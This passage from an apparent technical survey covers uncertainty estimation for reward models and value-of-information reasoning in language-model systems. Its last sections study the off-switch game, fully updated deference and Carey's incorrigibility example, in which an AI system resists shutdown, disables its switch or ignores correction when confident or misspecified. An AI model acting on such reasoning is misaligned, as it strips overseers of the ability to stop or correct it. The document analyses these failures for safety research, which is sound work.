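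Disagreement among the heads doesn't measure uncertainty about the embedding. If the frozen model gives a true and a false answer nearly the same embedding, each head will score the two answers nearly the same, and the heads' agreement that the answers are about equally good will look like confidence.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) modifies deeper layers of the network with moderate extra memory. It keeps each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have about 66,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. An ensemble stores one copy of the language model and K sets of these adapters. But each set changes the calculation throughout the network, so scoring a response takes K full passes.

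Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using a single trained network. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's values to zero at each training step, and is normally switched off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, scores the same response under K random selections, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward model. It trains a policy directly on preferences and recovers the reward by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy:

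r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z,

where β is now the price of moving away from the reference policy. Dropout acts just before the policy's last layer, so only that layer's calculation has to be repeated. The method is cheap, but the spread of the scores depends on a dropout rate that the developer chooses, as well as on the data.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and estimates how much its weights could change before the network fits the data noticeably worse. The calculation is easiest to follow for a linear head, where it fits on a page.

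Let z be the embedding of a response, and let the reward be θ·z, the sum of the embedding's entries weighted by θ. The prior for θ is a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ in every direction. For comparison i, let dᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻ be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(θ·dᵢ). Taking the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, and dropping constants, gives

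J(θ) = Σ −log σ(θ·dᵢ) + (λ/2) · |θ|².

The most probable weights, θ̂, are those that minimise J. This is ordinary reward-model training with a penalty on large weights. The next step is to measure how sharply J curves around θ̂. Its matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI, with pᵢ = σ(θ̂·dᵢ).

Here dᵢdᵢᵀ is the outer product, the matrix of products of every pair of entries of dᵢ, and I is the identity matrix. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for a comparison with even odds and about 0.02 for one with a 98% favourite, so closer comparisons get more weight.

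Near θ̂ the slope of J is zero, which leaves

J(θ) ≈ J(θ̂) + ½ · (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

The posterior is proportional to exp(−J), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a bell curve. Its mean is θ̂ and its covariance matrix is H⁻¹. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of θ, it also follows a bell curve, with

mean θ̂·z and variance u(y)² = zᵀH⁻¹z.

Suppose λ = 1 and the embedding has just two features, the amount of detail in a response and the number of legal citations. The training data contain 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of detail and 4 between responses that differ by one citation.

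| | Detail | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 4 |
| Choices of the response with more | 74 | 3 |
| Most probable weight | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Entry in H | 100 × 0.197 + 1 = 20.7 | 4 × 0.235 + 1 = 1.94 |
| Variance of the weight | 0.048 | 0.516 |

No comparison mixes the two features, so the other entries of H are zero. Suppose one new response has two units of detail and no citations, and another has no detail and four citations. Their average rewards are almost equal, at 1.99 and 2.02, so an ordinary reward model would treat them as equally good. But the variance is 2² × 0.048 = 0.19 for the first and 4² × 0.516 = 8.3 for the second, giving standard deviations of 0.44 and 2.9. The second response could therefore plausibly be excellent or have a reward below zero. If the person had answered 100 comparisons about citations, as they did about detail, the second response's variance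 would have been 0.77.

The problem of absolute levels also appears in this formula. A feature that describes only the prompt has the same value for both responses, so it is zero in every dᵢ. Its weight keeps the prior variance of 1/λ however much data arrives, and zᵀH⁻¹z includes that variance. The variance of the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt is (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′), where shared features cancel.

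This model is logistic regression on feature differences. Liu and colleagues point out that existing statistical tools can therefore give confidence intervals for differences in reward.

The calculation does not work for a whole language model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives three reasons. Computing the Hessian takes a full pass over a dataset that keeps growing, and storing it takes space proportional to the square of the number of weights. The Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues, in which case its inverse is not a valid covariance. Cercola et al. therefore freeze the language model and compute the exact Hessian only for a head of about 512 weights, which gives a matrix of about 260,000 entries. The reward model's training does not have to change.

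*RewardUQ* simplifies further by omitting the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). These depend on θ̂, so keeping them would require recomputing the whole sum whenever the head changed. Without them, each new comparison adds only its own dᵢdᵢᵀ. But the factors never exceed 0.25, so omitting them gives every comparison at least four times its proper weight. The resulting variance is better read as a relative measure than as a literal one.

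### Laplace-LoRA

A linear head shares the weakness of all heads on a frozen model. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, extended the Laplace approximation to every layer by applying it to the LoRA weights. In Llama 2 7B, rank-8 adapters have about 6 million weights. A full Hessian would still have 36 trillion entries, so the method, called Laplace-LoRA, takes several more steps:

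1. Fine-tune the adapters in the usual way.
2. Replace the Hessian of the data term with the Fisher information F. This is the average outer product of the gradients of the log-probability, using answers drawn from the model's own predictions. It cannot curve downwards, and for a linear head it equals the weighted sum above.
3. Ignore interactions between layers. Within each layer, approximate F by combining two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. This is a Kronecker factorisation.
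4. Compress the larger of the two. For a thin matrix of 8 by 4,096, the factors are 8 by 8 and 4,096 by 4,096, and the second is as big as the original weight matrix. Laplace-LoRA stores only a low-rank version of it.
5. Treat the network as linear in the adapter weights near θ̂. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to those weights, the output's variance is gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for methods of this kind, gives the covariance in the same form. For a linear head, the gradient g is the embedding z, so the formula extends zᵀH⁻¹z. The same approximation also gives an estimate of P(D), so one can choose the prior's λ by maximising this estimate on the training set, without separate validation data.

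Yang and colleagues first tested the method on multiple-choice questions, where fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident. They measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups, weighted by group size. On a small common-sense dataset, the ECE was 31 percentage points after standard fine-tuning, 29 with Monte Carlo dropout, 25 with an ensemble of three LoRA models, and 23 with Laplace on the last layer only. Laplace on all the adapters reduced it to 2 and left accuracy unchanged. This used about 1% to 5% more memory, and Yang and colleagues put the extra time at about 1% if the calculation runs once, at the end of training.

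A method can improve calibration without detecting which inputs are unlike its training data. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the model's outputs by one number fitted on validation data, so it makes the same adjustment for familiar and unfamiliar questions. It still came close to Laplace-LoRA in several of the tests and beat it in one, with an ECE of 4.6 points against 7.5. Tests on unfamiliar subjects are more informative. A model fine-tuned on general-knowledge questions had an ECE of 35 points on law questions. Laplace-LoRA reduced this to 25, which was better than any of the alternatives tested there but still a large error.

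A second paper by Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), applied the method to a reward model, with Bradley–Terry as the likelihood. Each response gets a normal distribution centred on its ordinary score, and a system can use this distribution to limit over-optimisation. The paper also combined the method with ensembles, by averaging the members' scores and treating their errors as independent. Five members with a variance of 1 each then have a combined variance of 0.2. This is probably too low, because members trained on the same comparisons lack the same information. Treating the five instead as equally probable candidates for the correct model gives a variance of 1 plus the variance of their mean scores.

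Variational inference is an alternative here too. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes BLoB, which learns a mean and a spread for each entry of the adapter matrix A during fine-tuning. BLoB's developers reported better results than Laplace-LoRA's, but BLoB learns 1.4 times as many parameters as plain LoRA, while Laplace-LoRA adds none.

### Epistemic neural networks

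An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index, alongside the prompt and response. Fixing a randomly drawn index gives one complete reward function, and the variation between these functions represents epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which the index selects the member to use. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used such an ensemble, with ten small heads on a frozen model.

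*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model on Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The reward model has a main head that gives the best estimate, 100 small "prior" networks with fixed random weights, and 100 trained "differential" networks. For index 0, it returns the best estimate. For an index k from 1 to 100, it adds the outputs of prior network k and differential network k to that estimate.

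The fixed prior networks keep the members from converging on the same function where training data are missing. Suppose prior network 1 adds 2 points to a response's score and prior network 2 subtracts 1. If the training data include many similar responses, each differential network learns to cancel its prior network's contribution, because their sum has to match the recorded choices. If the data include none, nothing forces the contributions to cancel, and the members' predictions still differ.

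The main head and the language model train together on each batch of comparisons. The differential networks then train on the same batch with the language model frozen. Together, the extra networks add less than 5% to the parameter count.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested for epistemic uncertainty, which ordinary accuracy measures can miss, by scoring the probability that a model assigns to several answers jointly. In the earlier example, the two ensemble members predict 90% and 10%, so their average for a single answer is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. But if either member is right, two people asked the same question will agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two fair coins. After training on 40,000 comparisons, the epistemic network and an ordinary reward model predicted single answers about equally well, but the epistemic network predicted joint answers far better.

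### Heads that predict a variance

It may seem simpler to have the reward model output a variance directly. Several methods do this, with one output for the mean reward r(y) and another for a variance s²(y). They assume that the reward behind each choice is a random draw from a bell curve with this mean and variance. The predicted choice probability is then the average of

σ(r(y) − r(y′) + ε), where ε has variance s²(y) + s²(y′).

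Adding noise moves this probability towards 50%. Training therefore raises s² where people's answers are more evenly split than the difference in mean reward would predict, and lowers it where they agree. So s² measures disagreement among people, which is aleatoric uncertainty. On responses unlike any in the training data, s² is an extrapolation and may well be small.

Choices between a single pair of responses cannot identify the variance of the noise in the reward. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, the reward difference could be 0.4 with no noise, or about 0.8 with a noise variance of 8. *RewardUQ* avoids the extra noise by assuming that the reward function is deterministic and that Bradley–Terry accounts for all the randomness in people's choices.

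In the simulated feedback of Dwaracherla and colleagues, based on a reward model trained on real preferences, two answers to the same question matched only 62% of the time on average, about the rate that a 75–25 split on every question would produce. A system that mistook this variation for a lack of data would keep asking questions on which answers will never agree.

### Do the estimates track the errors?

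Gleave and Irving ran an early test of ensemble uncertainty in language reward models, using models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and human comparisons of summaries. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was much less useful. When they used this disagreement to pick 4,096 comparisons for labelling from a large pool, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

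To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and used its predicted probabilities to generate new labels, so they knew the exact aleatoric uncertainty of every comparison. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data and checked whether the members disagreed most where their average prediction was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. They calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

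They suspected that the members were too alike because all of them came from the same pretrained model. Later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues support this. At every model size, when one reward model picked the best of several responses, models that shared its pretraining also tended to overrate that response, while models with different pretraining rated it much lower. LoRA ensembles raise the same concern, and Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper cites a proposal for extra regularisation to make the adapters more diverse.

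Gleave and Irving studied only one task, and they thought that thousands of ensemble members might be enough. Their system had to choose from a fixed pool of comparisons, which they warned could understate the value of uncertainty estimates. The networks of Asghari and colleagues also share one pretrained model, but their system generated new responses to compare and needed a tenth as many comparisons. An uncertainty estimate can be good enough to choose informative comparisons even if it poorly predicts the error in any one score.

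### RewardUQ

Most studies use one method and judge it by its final results, which makes the methods hard to compare. *RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, tested four methods under the same conditions.

| Method | Set-up | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 heads on a frozen model | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one policy, 20 random selections | 4 billion |
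| Bayesian linear head | one head with a Laplace approximation | 32 billion |

The smallest models had 0.6 billion parameters. Some runs started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models, and others from versions of Qwen 3 that their developers had already tuned for reward prediction on about 26 million preference pairs. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). The test set was RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

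Besides accuracy and ECE, *RewardUQ* measures whether the uncertainty bounds hold. The highest plausible probability that a person prefers y to y′ comes from the upper bound on y's reward and the lower bound on that of y′. The expected bound calibration error records how far observed frequencies fall outside such limits. A model can get a perfect result on this measure by making its bounds uselessly wide, so *RewardUQ* also rewards confidence in the right places. It calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With T correct and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the ranking score is

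CT / (T + 0.2·F) − CF / (F + 0.2·T).

A model that makes 80 correct predictions (50 confident) and 20 wrong ones (5 confident) scores 50/84 − 5/36 = 0.46. It would score zero if its bounds were so wide that no prediction was confident.

The Bayesian linear head, the simplest of the four methods, had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Calibration was similar across methods, with an ECE generally below 0.1. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

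The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model was already tuned for reward prediction. When they started from the general Qwen 3 models, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can adapt the features. Most earlier studies had started from general models, so their results may understate how well the frozen-model methods can perform. However, a head on a tuned model measures only the uncertainty left by the head's own training comparisons. Any mistake the tuned model learned from its 26 million pairs is part of the frozen embedding, so the uncertainty estimates from a linear head or an ensemble of heads cannot reflect it.

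*RewardUQ* did not use any of these estimates to train a policy, in order to keep their quality separate from the many settings that affect reinforcement learning. But RewardBench uses fixed pairs of responses, and a policy in training moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. A method could score well on the benchmark and still give those responses narrow bounds.

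## Acting on the average reward, and when to ask instead

Even with a perfect posterior over reward functions, a system still needs a rule for choosing what to do. The usual rule is to maximise expected reward. The system works out how good each option would be under every candidate reward function, weights the results by the candidates' probabilities, and takes the option with the highest total. For a one-off decision, this rule does not use the spread that the methods of the previous section estimate. The spread starts to matter when the system can ask a question before it acts.

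### Why only the mean counts

Write R̄(y) for the posterior mean reward of response y, which is Σ P(R | D) · R(y) over the candidates R. The expected reward of a policy π is then

Σ_R P(R | D) · Σ_y π(y) · R(y) = Σ_y π(y) · Σ_R P(R | D) · R(y) = Σ_y π(y) · R̄(y).

The first expression scores the policy under each candidate and averages the scores. The last averages the candidates into a single reward function and scores the policy on that. They are equal because the averages over candidates and over responses can be taken in either order. They remain equal with a KL penalty, since β · KL(π‖π₀) is the same for every candidate. The best policy under the penalty is therefore π₀(y) · exp(R̄(y)/β) / Z, which is the earlier formula with the mean reward in place of the single learned one.

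In the running example, the mean rewards are 4.0 for A, 5.8 for B, 4.9 for C and 3.3 for D. The system gives B, even though there is a 20% chance that B is worth −8. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all four responses equally often, it would give B 60% of the time, C 25%, A 10% and D 5%. A fifth response worth 5.8 under all three candidates would be no better than B by this rule.

The argument also covers behaviour over time, because a policy's total discounted reward is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes the well-known result that an agent in a Markov decision process can replace a distribution over reward functions with its average. The paper adds that this holds only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward function.

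Averaging the reward over candidate utility functions ignores their spread, and this is a choice that the expected utility hypothesis doesn't settle. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) builds on this hypothesis, under which a person prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. The person's utilities then already reflect any dislike of risky outcomes. But the hypothesis concerns gambles whose outcomes the person values in a known way, not how cautious a system should be when it is unsure which utility function the person has. Other rules, such as averaging exponentials of the reward, do respond to the spread.

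### Averaging candidates, ensemble members and weights

Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate's prediction by its posterior probability. If the person's rationality coefficient α is 0.2, they would choose B over C with probability 69% under R1, 65% under R2 and 12% under R3. The weighted average is 56%.

These weights rarely stay spread out, because the logarithm of the odds between two candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one candidate is right, and it averages over the candidates only until the data show which. Suppose R1 is true and the person keeps comparing B with C. The odds of R1 against R3 reach 99 to 1 after about 4 answers on average, but the odds of R1 against R2 take about 930 answers to get there, because R1 and R2 predict nearly the same choices. If the person compared B with D instead, the odds of R1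 against R2 would reach 99 to 1 after about 10 answers.

An ensemble mean can instead weight every member equally, as in *RewardUQ*. Equal weights are correct if the members are samples from the posterior, because a probable reward function turns up more often among the samples. If the members are just different candidates, equal weights ignore the evidence about which one fits best. With weights of one third each in the running example, the means become 4.0, 3.3, 4.3 and 4.0, and the system chooses C instead of B. More data never changes the weights of such an ensemble and can only make its members more alike.

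A third method averages the networks' weights and keeps a single network. The best-known version is WARM (weight-averaged reward models), introduced by Ramé and colleagues in 2024. For linear heads on a shared embedding z, this is the same as averaging the rewards, since the average of θ₁·z and θ₂·z is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)·z. It is not the same for deeper networks, such as one that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), always returns zero. Weight averaging therefore works only if the networks' weights have stayed close together, which is more likely if they all start from the same pretrained model.

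Combining the members into one network means that scoring a response takes a single pass, however many members there were, but it leaves no disagreement to measure. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading the distributional signal for robustness. Losing the signal doesn't matter for a one-off decision, which uses only the mean, but a system that has to decide when to ask needs it.

### The unit of reward

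Averages only make sense if the candidates use the same unit. Suppose someone multiplies every value of R3 by three. Its ranking of the responses is unchanged, and so is its favourite, A. But the averages are not:

| Response | R1 (0.5) | R2 (0.3) | Tripled R3 (0.2) | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| B | 10 | 8 | −24 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
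| D | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

C now has the highest mean, just above A's, so the choice moves from B to C. Tripling R3 tripled its influence on the average, although its probability is still 20%. Shifting R3's zero point would not change the choice, because adding 100 to every value of R3 would raise all four means by 20.

In a neural ensemble, one member's rewards can have a larger scale than the others' because it trained for longer or with a weaker penalty on large weights. A common remedy is to normalise each member's rewards before averaging, as Christiano and colleagues did with the small ensemble in their 2017 experiments.

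One way to normalise is to set each candidate's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. In the example this gives means of 0.40, 0.74, 0.53 and 0.48 for A to D, so B wins whether or not someone has tripled R3. But the result depends on which options are on the list. If we add a response E worth −90 under R1, 4 under R2 and −8 under R3, the range of R1 grows so much that the other four responses get almost equally high scores under it. No sensible rule would choose E, but adding it changes the other means to 0.67, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.93, and the system switches from B to D.

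Dividing each candidate by its standard deviation across the options is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but the result still depends on the list, so adding near-copies of one response can change the outcome. Both methods also assume that every candidate has equally much at stake. If the responses were almost equally good under R2, normalising would make those trivial differences count as much as large differences under another candidate.

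A different approach averages the probability that the person would prefer each response to a fixed baseline. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no candidate can dominate the average. However, a response 12 points worse than the baseline then counts almost the same as one 1,200 points worse, which hides the cases where a mistake would be disastrous.

Bradley–Terry offers a more principled unit, in which one extra point always multiplies the odds of being chosen by the same factor. This works when all the candidates describe one person with one level of noise, but not when they come from different people, because someone who answers carelessly will seem to care less about everything. None of these methods gives a fully satisfactory unit, so it is worth checking whether a plausible change of scale would change the decision, as it would the choice of B.

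### What an answer is worth

If the system could find out which reward function is true before it acts, it would give B under R1, D under R2 and A under R3. Its expected reward would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.5. Without that knowledge, its highest possible expected reward is 5.8, so knowing the true function would add 2.7.

The same calculation works for any question. Let V(b) be the expected reward of the best response under the belief b, and let b_a be the belief after answer a. The value of information of a question q is

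VoI(q) = Σ P(a | q, b) · V(b_a) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It can never be negative. A system could always ignore the answer and keep its old choice, which would earn V(b) on average, so picking the best response after each answer does at least as well. And the value is zero unless some answer would change the choice.

A question can therefore be informative but nearly worthless. The table compares several questions in the running example, assuming truthful answers. It gives each question's information, which is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief, in bits.

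| Question | Information | Expected reward after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is R1 true? | 1.00 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Is R2 true? | 0.88 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| Is R3 true? | 0.72 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| Which one is true? | 1.49 | 8.5 | 2.7 |

Asking about R2 yields more information than asking about R3 but is worth an eighth as much. The answer "not R3" makes B safe to give, but B could still be terrible if the answer is "not R2".

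*CLEAT* (2026) gives a starker example. An agent earns 1 for correctly predicting a fair coin flip X, and 0 otherwise. It can learn either X or an unrelated quantity W with K equally likely values. For large K, learning W gives far more information but leaves the expected reward at one half, while learning X raises it to 1. *CLEAT* also argues that the value of an answer depends on the policy that will use it, so an agent that ignores what it learned about X gains nothing from asking.

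People seldom answer questions about reward functions directly, but they can compare two responses. Asking this person to compare B with C is worth 2.3, most of the value of full knowledge, if α = 1, but only 0.8 if α = 0.2. A system that overestimates how reliably people choose will therefore ask too many questions.

Finding the best single question is easy enough when there are few candidates. Planning a series of questions is much harder, because the value of the first question depends on what the system might ask next. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis note that work on preference elicitation usually approximates the optimal plan because computing it is intractable.

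### Language models that decide when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) applies the formula to language-model agents. The agent keeps asking the highest-value question until no question's value exceeds a fixed penalty c for asking, and then it acts. The inputs to the formula all come from prompting the model, which lists probabilities for what the user might want, predicts how the user would answer a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question under each possibility, and restates its probabilities after each imagined answer.

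They tested the value-of-information rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main baselines either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning. It also accounts for the stakes, which a confidence threshold cannot do. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correctly guessed animal earned 1, and the agent kept questioning patients for several rounds after the threshold method had stopped.

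The exceptions came in the guessing and diagnosis tasks with Gemini. There, the rule beat the best rival by 1.36 points when the penalty per question was 0.05, but lost by 0.90 when it was 0.10. At 0.20 the rule scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. A system with accurate beliefs should do at least as well on average as one that asks nothing, because it can always choose not to ask. The model must therefore have overestimated what it would learn. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnosis than for animals.

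A system can also learn what the user wants by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the value of the correction an action may prompt when it values that action. If a mistake would do little harm and the user will point it out, the system may do better to try something than to ask first. This would be a bad idea in the running example if the −8 stood for irreversible damage.

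### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

During training, a reward model scores far too many responses for people to check, but a slower and more accurate model can judge some of them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. Its reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 6,800 human comparisons. It takes two responses at once and predicts the difference in reward, so the arbitrary zero point of each prompt doesn't affect the prediction. Its last layer is a Gaussian process, which computes epistemic uncertainty with nearly the same formula as the Laplace approximation for a linear head. The system sends pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

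Xu and colleagues deliberately left aleatoric uncertainty out of the threshold, since a better judge cannot do much about it.

To test whether choosing pairs by uncertainty helped, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two benchmarks. RM-Bench is the harder of the two, with responses that pit content against attractive style.

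| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 9% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | all | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 11% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 44% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | all | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs captured most of the benefit of sending all of them. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests they were harder. Uncertainty routing still did better for a given amount of time, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 361 seconds to reach 88.2%.

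The benefit shrank when Xu and colleagues used the scores to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% with about 18% of pairs sent to it at random, and 29.8% with a similar share chosen for their uncertainty. On MT-Bench, random routing with about a third as many calls did as well as the best uncertainty routing. So there is strong evidence that routing improves reward labels, but only weak evidence that it improves the final model.

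A threshold on uncertainty also leaves out half of the value of information. Suppose a system has to pick one of two responses, and its belief about the difference in reward is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Learning the true difference is worth

s · φ(m/s) − |m| · Φ(−|m|/s),

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. For m = 0 and s = 1 this is 0.40. For m = 3 and s = 2 it is only 0.06, because the answer would probably confirm the choice. A threshold on s sends the second pair to the judge before the first. Policy training uses the size of each difference as well as its sign, so the formula does not carry over exactly, but a router that considered m would probably waste fewer calls.

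Routing also treats the judge's verdict as almost certainly right. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 21% of the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, and querying it again would not correct errors it makes consistently.

### The off-switch game

The most discussed application of this reasoning is to the question of whether a machine would let people switch it off. A system with a fixed goal generally has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change that.

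In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U and the robot does not. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's reward. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0 in every case. Hence

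E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The gap between them, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)]. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. This is a case of the theorem about the value of information, where the robot learns from whether the human uses the off switch.

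If the action is response B, acting at once is worth 5.8 and switching off is worth 0. If the system waits, the person allows B under R1 and R2 and stops it under R3, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.4. The incentive to keep the off switch working is therefore 7.4 − 5.8 = 1.6, which is the 20% probability of R3 multiplied by the loss of 8 that the person prevents.

The result depends on the person pressing the switch for a reason. If presses were random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Real people fall somewhere between perfectly rational and random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them with a logistic rule, in which they allow an action worth U with probability σ(U/τ), where τ is 1/α. In the example, waiting remains best until τ reaches about 5.9. At that value, the person would stop a response worth 10 about 16% of the time. Above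 it, the system does better to act without asking.

For a belief about U that follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, they proved that

Δ = s² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π′ is how steeply the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and a correction means the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decision follows U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random. A robot that is certain about U waits only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, if the person is not fully rational, a robot that learns from the person's messages can have a reason to keep the switch only if it is uncertain.

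Sometimes the robot should not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible. Designers also can't make a robot more deferential by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence warrants without losing some of the value it produces. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true posterior, and value fell faster with added uncertainty when the robot had more actions to choose from.

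### Does the deference last?

In this game, a system defers to get information, and it stops deferring when it has enough. If further evidence reduces the probability of R3 from 20% to 0.1%, the incentive to wait with B falls from 1.6 to about 0.008. A slight delay, or a small chance that the person presses the switch by mistake, then outweighs that incentive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have turned this into a general objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI system that gives equal probability to three utility functions and is starting to act on the first. It sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and concludes that the first function is wrong. Suppose it now has three options. It could pursue a compromise between the other two functions, which would score 4 under either. It could shut down,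 and people left to themselves would achieve 7 under whichever is true. Or it could avoid the shutdown, find out which function is true by studying people, and then pursue it. If it expects to score 10 that way, it will resist being shut down.

Arbital argues that making the uncertainty impossible to resolve would not fix the problem, because the system would then average over it, as the proof at the start of this section shows, and behave as if it had one fixed goal. The problem can also arise before the learning is over, because a system that can foresee what it will conclude already has a reason to protect its future self.

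Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Pressing the switch is the only source of information in their model, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

Defenders of the approach answer that a system which has really learned what people want would be right to carry on, because shutting it down would leave people worse off by their own standards. The argument is valid, but it makes the strong assumption that the evidence will lead to the right reward function. For that to happen, the right function must be among the candidates, and the model of human behaviour must be good enough to find it. Arbital accepts the argument when this assumption holds, and says that such a system would hardly need an off switch. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates what happens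 when it fails, using an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and might ask about it, but no answer would make it reconsider the paperclips.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this failure. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows which value is correct. A programming mistake has a 10% chance of flipping a sign, which makes the system treat the −50 as +54. A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person says, since it seems better in both cases. In 5% of games, the system is faulty and the true value is −50. These games lower the average score by 2.5 points, more than all the other games can add to it. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty system also calculates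 that it should ignore the instruction to switch off.

The same thing can happen in the running example. If the designers had left out R3, the system would believe that B is worth at least 8. It would then interpret any attempt to stop it as a slip.

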